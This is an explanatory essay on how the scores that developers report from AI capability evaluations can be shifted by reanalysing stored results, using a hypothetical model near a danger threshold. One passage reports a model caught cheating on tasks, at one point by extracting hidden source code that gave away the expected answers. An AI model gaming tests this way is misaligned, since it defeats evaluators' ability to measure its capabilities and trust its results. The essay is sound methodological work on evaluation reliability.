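The 80% figure is invented, and researchers have to measure how much real analysis paths disagree. But the model shows that searching through closely related analyses does less harm than the formula for independent analyses suggests.

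Agreement is also weaker evidence when the results are correlated. If twenty regradings all put Heron below the line, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, because any flaw in the original run affects them all. The prompt may have been poor, or the 200 questions may by chance have suited Heron badly. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, dealt with a similar problem in ranking AI models by their combined results on many tests. If every test has equal weight, listing one of them several times gives it extra influence without adding any information. When they did this deliberately, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in an equally weighted ranking, but by 0.63 places when the method gave less weight to tests that resembled one another.

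A worse problem remains even after allowing for correlation. The formulas assume that the analyst tries paths without knowing the results in advance, but Heron's analyst could see every mark before she chose a path. To get from 62% to below 60%, she needed to find fault with only 11 of the 124 right answers. A determined analyst could probably do that whether or not Heron belonged below 60%. The probability of a favourable report is then close to 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also close to 1, even if she ran only one calculation.

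### Reporting the best of several scores

Searching for a convenient result also changes the score a company reports. Each run of a test gives the model's true score plus some random error, so a company that runs the test several times and reports the most convenient score is partly selecting for random error that favours its conclusion.

With two runs, the size of this effect is easy to work out. The lower score equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them, and the average is right in the long run. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the expected gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, so the lower score will on average be about 0.56s too low. With more runs, the expected error can be calculated numerically. It grows more slowly as runs are added, from about 1.16s for the best of five to 1.54s for the best of ten, 1.87s for twenty and 2.25s for fifty.

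Heron's standard error was about 3.4 percentage points. Suppose that its true score is 62% and that the company runs ten tests, each with 200 new questions. On average, the lowest score will be 5.3 points below the true score, or just under 57%, and the company could report that Heron was comfortably below the threshold without altering any marks. If it wanted to advertise Heron's knowledge of biology instead, it could report the highest score from the same ten tests, about 67%.

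Reanalysing one set of transcripts gives less room to lower the score, because the luck of which questions were on the test is the same in every analysis and only variation between analyses can lower it. If different graders' totals vary around 62% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the lowest of twenty will on average be about 2 points lower, at 60%. Trying twenty graders would therefore still give a roughly even chance of getting Heron under the line. A reader who knew how many graders the company had tried, and how much their totals varied, could correct the result by adding the 2 points back, but the revised card gives neither figure.

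### Judging the procedure that produced the report

All of these calculations depend on what the analyst would have done if the results had been different, which a reader can't learn from the reported score. *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates why this matters with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Each box has features, such as a blue stamp, that are more or less common on boxes with diamonds. The boxes' owners bid for a clever arguer, who will argue for the higher bidder's box. The owner of box B wins, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above it with every feature that favours box B. Yudkowsky argues that this conclusion is evidence only of who paid more, because the arguer would have written it whatever the boxes looked like. If a curious person had instead listed all the features first and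 then written down a probability, that probability would have depended on the boxes.

Ignoring the arguer's case altogether would go a little too far. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) replied that making a convincing case for something false is often hard, so a convincing case is still some evidence. Likewise, the likelihood ratio of 2.5 for ten independent paths is above 1, so that result still counts as evidence. The evidence is weaker the more easily someone could have made the case for a false claim, and that is fairly easy with 200 questions and a free choice of which to drop.

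Yudkowsky's follow-up, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), asks what to do with facts that are true but selected. Imagine a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right conclusion depends on how they chose those flips:

- If they picked the three flips before tossing the coin, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. The odds are 8 to 1, or 89%.
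- If they always report three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three, the report is hardly informative. A coin that favours heads gives at least three in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time. The probability rises only to 59%.
- If they report every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability that the coin favours heads is just 6%.

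A selected fact can even count against the side that offers it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on the website Gwern.net, models arguments as random draws of varying strength. If a source shows only its strongest arguments and these are weak, a reader should infer that the ones it held back were weaker still. So if Heron's company had spent weeks on a quality review and could only get the score down to 61%, that would be a reason to think Heron really was above the line.

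Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), gives a useful check on this kind of reasoning. Before a reader sees a piece of evidence, the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal their current belief. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Suppose a reader thinks Heron has a 50% chance of belonging below the line, and the company has committed to a single path. The reader should expect a favourable report 42.5% of the time, which would raise their belief to 94%, and an unfavourable one 57.5% of the time, which would lower it to 17%. Weighted by how likely each report is, these two beliefs average to the original 50%. If the company can try ten independent paths, a favourable report becomes more likely, at 70%, but raises belief only to 71%. If the company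 is certain to produce a favourable report, there is no unfavourable outcome to balance it, so the report can't change the reader's belief.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life was taken as proof that an accused woman was guilty, and so was a good one, since witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, but Spee had heard enough cases to know both. In the reversal test, readers of a system card work out how the opposite result could have been used to support the same conclusion.

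Readers still have no grounds to dismiss a reanalysis just because the company wanted a particular result. Yudkowsky warns against doing so in both essays on the clever arguer, and notes that a blue stamp on box B is still evidence.

### When silence is evidence

An analyst's omissions can also be informative. In a comment under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes and drop sharply when he stops, because the listener then knows that the arguer has no more to offer.

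The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this idea in separate papers in 1981. They considered sellers who know the quality of their product and can stay silent about it but can't lie. To see how their result works, suppose that each AI developer has given its model a hazard grade from 1 (safest) to 10, that all grades are equally common, and that readers know every developer has graded its model. Each developer wants its model to seem as safe as possible, and can either publish the grade or say nothing.

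If nobody published, readers would assume the average grade of 5.5, so developers with grades from 1 to 5 would do better to publish. Readers would then know that a silent developer had a grade between 6 and 10, with an average of 8, so those with a 6 or 7 would publish as well. The average for the rest would be 9, so those with an 8 would publish, and then those with a 9. Only developers with a 10 would have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. Readers could then treat silence as an admission of the worst result, and developers would reveal almost everything without a law requiring them to.

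By this logic, if a company has regraded Heron ten ways and publishes three of the scores, readers should assume the other seven were as bad as possible. But this reasoning relies on assumptions that often fail for AI evaluations.

The first assumption is that readers know the information exists. Suppose only half the developers have graded their models, and readers can't tell which. Silence might now mean a bad grade or no grade. Developers with grades from 1 to 6 still publish, but those with a 7 or worse stay silent. Readers will estimate a silent developer's grade at about 6.4, so a developer with a 10 looks much better than it should. This is the usual situation with reanalysis, because outsiders seldom know how many analyses a company has tried.

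Unravelling also requires disclosure to be harmless and effortless. Publishing transcripts about dangerous laboratory work could help someone do it, and even harmless transcripts take staff time to prepare. If readers accept that a company might keep quiet for such reasons, they can infer less from its silence. A company whose real worry is bad publicity can also give these reasons.

Readers must also be able to check what a company does publish, know which result it would prefer, and assume the worst when it says nothing. The last condition may be the least realistic, because if most readers take Heron's 59% at face value and never wonder about other scores, the company loses nothing by leaving them out. It also isn't always clear which result a company prefers. A developer may want a model to look capable to customers and harmless to regulators, so leaving out a high biology score could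 be modesty towards customers or concealment from regulators.

### Does it matter when someone thought of the analysis?

Suppose Heron's company instead published all 200 transcripts, the answer keys, its code, and every alternative analysis it had considered, with the results. Philosophers of science disagree about whether readers should still care that the analyst chose her analysis in April. Their debate contrasts prediction, where a theory fits data that nobody used to build it, with accommodation, where somebody built the theory to fit the data. Predictivists hold that data support a theory more strongly when the theory predicted them.

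In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason accounts for the extra support, so a lucky guess gains nothing from being made early. Colin Howson later gave an example in which data strongly support a hypothesis built entirely from them. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and finds that a certain share are black. They then propose that about the same share of all the tickets in the urn are black.

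On this view, only the data, the hypothesis and background knowledge determine how strong the support is. The analyst's hopes and the date she had her idea have no bearing on what Heron can do. This is compatible with the likelihood ratio's fall from 16 to 2.5, which happened because readers didn't see all the results. Once the company has published everything, readers can work from the transcripts, and it makes no difference whether the analyst thought of her rule in February or April.

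The strongest intuition that timing matters comes from an example by Patrick Maher. One person records 99 coin flips and then predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 flips before the first one and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for the last flip and have the same 99 results as evidence, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more. Maher argues that guessing 99 flips by luck is so improbable that the second person must have some reliable method. Here the timing matters because it is evidence about the method. The encyclopedia calls this weak predictivism and quotes one philosopher who considers it uncontroversial. It suggests that timing matters most when readers can't examine the method directly.

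Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit those errors as well as the real pattern, and then do badly on new data. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If nobody can see the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to prefer hers, because it suggests that she didn't overfit. But if both theories can be compared directly, how each was built no longer matters.

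One way to make that comparison is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a type of model will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version gives to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A model with more parameters therefore has to fit the data better to get the same score.

If Heron's company published everything, readers could look for overfitting in the exclusion rule. "Drop questions with two correct answers" has few details to adjust, whereas "Drop questions of more than 90 words that mention temperature and have two arguable answers" looks like somebody fitted it to 14 particular questions. Readers could also write an exclusion rule using half of the questions and apply it to the other half. If the rule lowers the score only in the half used to write it, it probably fits noise.

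Annie changes her theory to fit the data, whereas Heron's company announced its theory in March, that the model was below the threshold, and changed how it handled the data in April. By the dates alone, this looks like a successful prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation can be better evidence than prediction because somebody who has already committed to a hypothesis has more motive to manipulate the data than somebody who is free to choose a hypothesis that fits. So stating a settled conclusion early doesn't protect against manipulation, and the date that matters is when the company fixed the analysis.

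### Severe tests and what the analyst would have done

The philosopher Deborah Mayo cares less about when a claim was made than about how severely it was tested. A test is severe to the extent that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false. Some claims built from the data meet this standard easily. For example, a teacher might average a class's exam scores and then state that average as a hypothesis. The calculation could hardly have produced that figure if the hypothesis were false.

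Mayo applies the same standard to discarding data, with the solar eclipse of 1919 as an example. Einstein's theory of general relativity predicted how far the sun would bend the light of distant stars, and two expeditions went to measure it. Two sets of results supported the prediction, but a third, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to refute it. The astronomers discarded the third set because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They excluded it late, and doing so favoured a famous theory, but Mayo considers the exclusion legitimate because there was good independent evidence of the damage. Robert Hudson disagrees, arguing that historical evidence gave some reason to doubt that the discarded results were unreliable. Both accept that the legitimacy of the exclusion depends on the evidence about the mirror.

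When an analyst has searched for a result, Mayo looks at the error rate of the whole search. If someone runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports whichever comes out positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This is the denominator of the likelihood ratio formula, with k = 20. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, calls this the "actual" error rate in Mayo's approach, as opposed to the 5% the researcher reports.

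Mayo and Keynes would disagree about Heron if the analyst succeeded on her first attempt. Suppose a complete log shows that she ran one analysis, which was favourable, but would have run nine more if it hadn't been. Someone who, like Keynes, thinks only the data and the hypothesis matter would say the likelihood ratio is 16, since the other nine analyses never happened. On Mayo's approach, the company used a procedure with a 40% chance of clearing a model that should have failed, and by luck the first analysis was favourable.

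The first answer seems right if the log is complete, because what an analyst planned to do next doesn't make a result less informative. But this only helps if she chose her analysis before seeing the data, and she had already read the transcripts. She could have rejected a dozen unpromising ideas without running them, and no log would show it. In practice, even a reader who agrees with Keynes in principle is therefore safer asking Mayo's question about the whole procedure when judging a reanalysis.

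Publishing everything would let other people carry out a severe test, though it wouldn't automatically make Heron's new score the result of one. They could mix the 14 doubtful questions with 40 others and ask biologists who didn't know how Heron had answered to pick out the ambiguous ones. If the biologists chose the same 14, the fault in the questions would be about as well established as Mayo thinks the damage to the mirror was.

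### Rubin's defence of post hoc analysis

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues in *The Costs of HARKing* (2022) that analysis after the fact can be sound. He says researchers who think of a hypothesis after seeing their results usually also support it with earlier theory and evidence, which readers can assess separately. In his example, a researcher discovers that students who ate an apple a day were in a better mood, then searches the literature and finds a theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples contain plenty of it. The result prompted the search, but readers can judge how plausible the hypothesis was without it, then use the result to revise that judgment up or down.

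Justifying a choice with reasons that don't depend on the results works well for exclusion rules. If a published guide to writing exam questions says that a question with two defensible answers is faulty, readers can agree without knowing how Heron scored. It doesn't matter that the analyst only opened the guide after a journalist called.

Rubin goes further, arguing that such a test remains valid even if readers are misled about when the researcher had the idea. In a summary of the article, he writes that readers can still criticise the theory, the methods, and any failure to correct for running many tests. This is harder to accept when a company reviews its own model. Readers could confirm that its rule about ambiguous questions is reasonable, but they couldn't tell if the company had tried five other reasonable rules and disliked the results. Not reporting those attempts seems to violate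 Rubin's own standards, since he allows researchers to leave out an earlier hypothesis only if they tested it poorly and it has no bearing on their conclusions.

In the 2026 paper, Rubin also disputes Mayo's error rates. If a researcher runs 20 tests of 20 different hypotheses and reports only the thirteenth, he says, the error rate for that hypothesis is still 5%, because there was only one chance to be wrong about it. The 64% applies to a different claim, that at least one of the 20 effects is real. He adds that these error rates cover only random sampling error, so the chance of being wrong about the wider scientific question may be much higher.

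Rubin's argument is persuasive for 20 unrelated hypotheses, but all the analyses of Heron address the same question. If the company would accept a favourable result from any of ten analyses as showing that Heron is below the line, it has ten chances to be wrong about the same thing. Even on Rubin's account, the higher error rate applies to that kind of claim. The company could avoid this by claiming only that Heron scores 59% with these 14 questions removed, which is true but not enough to justify a release.

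If the company published its data, code and alternative analyses, Rubin and the others would have little to object to. They would still tell readers to check different things: the transcripts, the number of adjustable parts in the exclusion rule, how easily a dangerous model could have passed, or whether anything outside the data supported the rule. Readers could also run their own alternatives instead of trusting the company's list. Some would doubtless look for the analysis that made Heron seem most dangerous, and their results would have to be discounted in the same way.

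Heron's transcripts, however, are about dangerous laboratory work, so the company would have good reason not to publish them. It could show them to a few outside experts instead. Everyone else would have to judge the score by what they knew of the procedure, including how many other analyses the experts were allowed to see.

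## The choices left open in stored AI evaluation results

Heron's analyst lowered the score by dropping 14 questions, but she could have kept every question and changed something else. The harm from searching through analysis paths depends on how many there are and how much their results differ. Researchers have measured how much several common choices change a result. Some change it by less than 10%, and one has changed it by a factor of more than 20.

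*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty choices that can change the result of an experiment on AI models. Roughly half concern the model, its tools or its prompt, and are fixed once the run is over. Most of the others concern which responses to count, how to score them and how to combine the scores, and researchers can still change these for as long as they have the transcripts.

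| Choice | What old records allow | What needs a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Which benchmarks or questions count | Dropping some, or reporting one subject alone | Adding questions |
| Which trials are invalid | Excluding trials after reading the transcripts | Replacing the excluded trials |
| Grader, rubric or judge model | Marking the stored answers again | Asking the model to answer in another format |
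| Refusals and cheating | Counting them as failures, counting cheats as successes, or leaving both out | Finding out whether the model could have done the task honestly |
| One attempt or the best of several | Applying any rule, if the run saved several attempts | Collecting more attempts |
| Comparison group | Switching to another model or group of people already tested | Testing new people or models |
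| How scores combine | Changing the weights or the fitted curve | Using a scoring rule that the model must know about in advance |
| Whether to blame the model or the test setup | Reclassifying a failure as a fault in the test | Fixing the fault and seeing whether the model then succeeds |

New runs require access to the tested model, which its developer may have changed or withdrawn since.

### Which questions count

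Suppose Heron's 200 questions covered three subjects. It got 68 out of 100 right on cell culture, 36 out of 60 on DNA work and 20 out of 40 on equipment, for a total of 124, or 62%. An analyst might argue that cell culture is in every textbook and so shouldn't count as dangerous help. Leaving out those questions lowers Heron's score to 56%. Another analyst who thought cell culture was the only relevant subject would report 68%.

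METR has published an unusually full account of how such choices affect one of its own measures, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The estimates come from about 230 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. In a March research note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons from stored runs in many different ways.

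One test left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, since a model might have seen them in training. For most models this changed the horizon by 5–10% at most, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The longer horizon is therefore probably not due to leaked answers. But METR could reasonably have chosen at the start to use only private tasks, and would then have published a figure 40% lower.

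METR considers the mix of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty in its time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction, and its published confidence intervals already allow for this. When two models are close, a very small change in the data can reverse their ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding that dropping 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first.

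### Who marks the answers

A grader can be right about nearly every answer and still shift the score if its mistakes mostly go in one direction. Suppose Heron actually got 124 questions right. A grader whose only mistakes were accepting ten wrong answers would give a score of 67%, while one whose only mistakes were rejecting ten right answers would give 57%. The company could truthfully describe either grader as 95% accurate.

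Real AI graders, usually called judges, differ in this way. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 question-answer pairs under several designs. The judges' accuracy rarely changed much, but their leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with more detailed instructions and shifted by up to 56.1 points when the researchers switched to another judge model.

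Rewording a judge model's instructions can change the result, even when the stored replies stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 requests from HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. One judge model then marked the same replies under 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Three of the prompts had the same structure and differed only in phrasing, yet they gave 13.3%, 15.3% and 33.3%. The prompt that gave 33.3% called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of, for example, a "senior AI safety evaluator".

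Other results from the same experiment hardly changed. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between about 3% and 5% under all 12 prompts, DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe model, and MiniMax M2 remained the safest. Most of the variation came from requests about copyrighted text, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a novel does any harm, so the judge's prompt has more influence on the copyright results. Zhang had no human marks to compare with, so the experiment can't show which prompt was right.

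Messing analysed 141 model answers from AILuminate, another safety test, using three judge models. Differences between the judges, including disagreements about particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. The average effect of the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. But a phrase that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient, and this interaction accounted for 12.4%. Such opposite effects can cancel out in an average across judges. Zhang's main experiment used a single judge, which would explain why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. An analyst who has already settled on one judge can therefore gain more from rewording its prompt than Messing's 0.5% suggests.

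Changing the judge can also alter a conclusion about people. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of a teaching programme in elementary schools. It had different AI models mark the pupils' original writing, then ran the trial's original statistical analysis on each model's marks. The programme's estimated effect varied substantially with the choice of model.

A total can stay the same even when many of the results behind it change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. The answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, stayed fixed. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and its verdicts produced a score for GPT-4.1 mini from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are level. Yorke tried eight sets of instructions for the judge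 and ran each at least twice.

With the default instructions, three identical runs gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But between any two of these runs, the judge changed its verdict on an average of 21.2% of the prompts, switching between a win, a loss and a tie. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Changing the instructions had these effects:

- **Putting accuracy first.** The score moved by only half a point, but the verdict differed on 26.9% of prompts, modestly more than in an identical rerun.
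- **Asking for a verdict without reasoning.** The score fell by 4.1 points to 49.4, which put GPT-4.1 mini slightly behind instead of ahead. The judge rarely reversed a winner, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

In an earlier, less controlled comparison, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the score by 0.2 points but changed the verdict on 38.3% of prompts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead lowered the score by 4 points.

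Yorke chose two closely matched models, so there were many near-ties that could easily change. Other pairs would probably give steadier verdicts, but people are most likely to reanalyse close results. Three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models, so a company that wanted a better rank could have got one by repeating the run. If an analyst regrades a few awkward answers and some of the marks change, the reason may only be that the judge is inconsistent.

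### Refusals, cheating and broken trials

If a model refuses to answer a question about dangerous knowledge, its developer can count the refusal as a wrong answer, leave the question out, or try to get an answer some other way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and counted refusals as wrong wherever a question had an objectively correct answer. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions.

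Suppose a model answered the other 334 questions and got 80% of them right. Its 267 correct answers would be 27% of the full thousand, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Leaving out the refusals would raise its score to 80%. The lower figure measures how often an ordinary user who asks directly would get a correct answer. It would be badly misleading in a rule-out evaluation, because a user who got round the refusals might be able to get all the information the model can provide.

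The treatment of cheating has produced the largest swing in these studies. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

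| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A developer that wanted to show its model was within safe limits could choose 11.3 hours and cite METR's standard practice, while a rival that wanted to cause alarm could choose 270 hours.

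METR published all three and considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion therefore didn't depend on how METR treated the cheating, but for the same reason the time-horizon test did little to support it.

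Broken trials raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide what caused the failure. Suppose eight of Heron's answers never arrived because the session timed out, and the grader marked them wrong. If the server was slow, those trials are invalid, and Heron's score is 124 out of 192, or 64.6%. If Heron rambled until time ran out, they are failures, and 62% is correct. The transcript may show which happened, but sometimes only a new run on a working server can.

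Formatting is a common cause of this uncertainty. In *Check The Scoreboard*, a comparison of scoring methods described below, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% on a set of grade-school science questions, but 0 when researchers asked it to give a probability for each option. It seems much more likely that the model failed to produce the requested format than that it lacked the scientific knowledge, though some tests should also measure the ability to follow instructions.

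Desai and colleagues dropped four tests because they suspected this kind of fault. On those four, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with published rankings, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.74 on ten other tests. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, which is weak evidence for excluding a test. However, the team chose which tests to drop by checking agreement with other people's rankings, so the choice didn't depend on whether a test supported the paper's conclusions.

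### How attempts and scores combine

Heron answered each question once. If the software had saved three answers to each, an analyst could choose among several ways to score them. Suppose Heron got all three answers right on 100 questions, two right on 24, one right on 24 and none on the other 52. Its average score would be 62%. It would score 74% if at least one of the three answers had to be right, and 50% if all three had to be right.

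The best summary depends on the danger. Someone who can recognise a correct answer, perhaps because a program runs or a reaction works, can keep asking until one appears, so the 74% is relevant. A novice who can't tell good advice from bad may need a model that is consistently right. A developer can choose the summary before the test. If it waits until the scores are in, it can pick whichever argument supports the number it prefers.

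The weight given to each subject can also change the conclusion. On the three invented subjects, Heron scored 68%, 60% and 50%. Averaging over all the questions gives 62%, with cell culture counting most because it has the most questions. Giving each subject equal weight lowers the average to 59.3%, which puts Heron under the line without dropping a question or changing a mark.

Some scoring rules need new runs because the model's instructions have to include them. Negative marking, for example, lets the model abstain and deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer to a four-option question, so random guessing gains nothing on average. If Heron's test had been multiple choice, an analyst could apply the penalty to the old answers and get 124 − 76/3 = 98.7 points, or 49%. That score would be unfair because Heron's instructions didn't say it could leave a question blank.

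*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) avoided this problem by giving 31 models new instructions for each of six alternative scoring rules. It used 1,000 questions from each of three tests. On ARC, the grade-school science test, negative marking ranked the models much as plain accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.94. Rewording the usual instructions gave a correlation of 0.93, so the penalty made no more difference than a paraphrase. For elimination scoring, in which a model lists the options it believes are wrong, the correlation was only 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place on accuracy and came 18th on elimination, while GPT-5 stayed in the top four under every rule. Elimination seems to test a partly different skill, so a company that adopted it after a disappointing accuracy score would be switching outcomes.

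METR's time horizons depend on a more complicated way of combining scores. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls along an S-shaped curve as the task gets longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR also reports the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so this stricter horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

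The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures on them make it much shallower, which can push the estimated 50% horizon up. METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Both changes are consistent with the formula, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours when h = 12 and β = 0.6, and 2.25 hours when h = 9 and β = 1. A company could present the same change as a loss or a gain in ability by choosing which horizon to publicise.

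METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The alternative that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting gave every model's curve the same steepness. Most of the choices METR examined would have lowered recent models' 50% horizons, but the estimates generally stayed within the very wide confidence intervals for that measure. Earlier in March, METR had also corrected a mistake in the original calculation, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

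### What the score is compared with

A score often supports a conclusion only when someone compares it with another score. Suppose Heron scores 62% on a test where biology graduates get 51% and specialists get 64%. The company could accurately report that Heron "falls short of human experts", and a critic could accurately report that it "beats trained biologists". The company could also describe Heron as a small improvement over an older model that scored 58%, or a large one over an older model that scored 45%. An analyst working from old records can change the comparison in this way if the other scores are already there, although the people or models may have taken the test under different conditions.

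The human times behind METR's horizons are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths recorded for the longest tasks are probably somewhat too high, because an unusually high figure is more often an overestimate than an underestimate. This would inflate the horizons of the most capable models.

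Capping every task at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%. METR also tried adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. That suggested a reduction of 25–40% for Opus 4.6 under the standard curve, but METR stresses that the method is very uncertain. Timing more people on the long tasks would be better than adjusting the existing data in any way.

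In January, one of the main contributors to the time-horizon work wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise these measurements are, and the March results support this.

### Several choices at once

With three sets of questions, three graders, three treatments of time-outs and two ways of averaging to choose from, Heron's analyst would have 54 possible analyses, and she could defend any of them.

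In a simulation, Vaccaro tested whether AI models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a later estimate. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each, Vaccaro calculated an index on which 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from clearly negative, meaning that the models' estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have reported consistent human-like anchoring by picking three models from different companies, or no anchoring by picking other specifications.

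This vivid demonstration doesn't measure how far reanalysis alone can move a finding, because only the outlier rule is purely a choice about old data. Changing any of the other five factors changes the experiment itself, and some of the spread is probably real, since models may differ in how prone they are to anchoring. Each specification also covers a single question, so its result is likely to be noisier than an average over all five questions. But someone who had already run the whole simulation could choose which models and questions to report without running anything new. This is why Vaccaro wants researchers to register their choices in advance.

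### Which choices matter most

The studies use different scales, so any ranking of these choices is rough. In tests of dangerous capabilities, how analysts treat refusals and cheating probably matters most. It can affect most of the questions at once, as with WMDP, or the few long tasks that determine the result, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Which tasks they include also matters a great deal when a model is near the limit of what the test can measure. METR's choice of curve likewise had its largest effects on Opus 4.6 because few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's success rate fell.

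The choice of judge matters much more when people could reasonably disagree about the answers than when there is an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt given to the tested models for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four differently worded prompts. METR likewise found that its choices to give less weight to groups of similar tasks and to include a set of very short ones each changed the horizons by less than 10%.

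Even a small effect can decide a case as close as Heron's, and the usual margin of error doesn't include it. Heron's standard error of 3.4 points reflects only the limited number of questions. In two applications, including the safety test, Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53–70% too small because they ignored choices such as the judge and the prompt. If the same were true of Heron, its real standard error would be between 7 and 11 points. Asking more questions wouldn't remove the extra uncertainty, because the same judge would score all the new answers.

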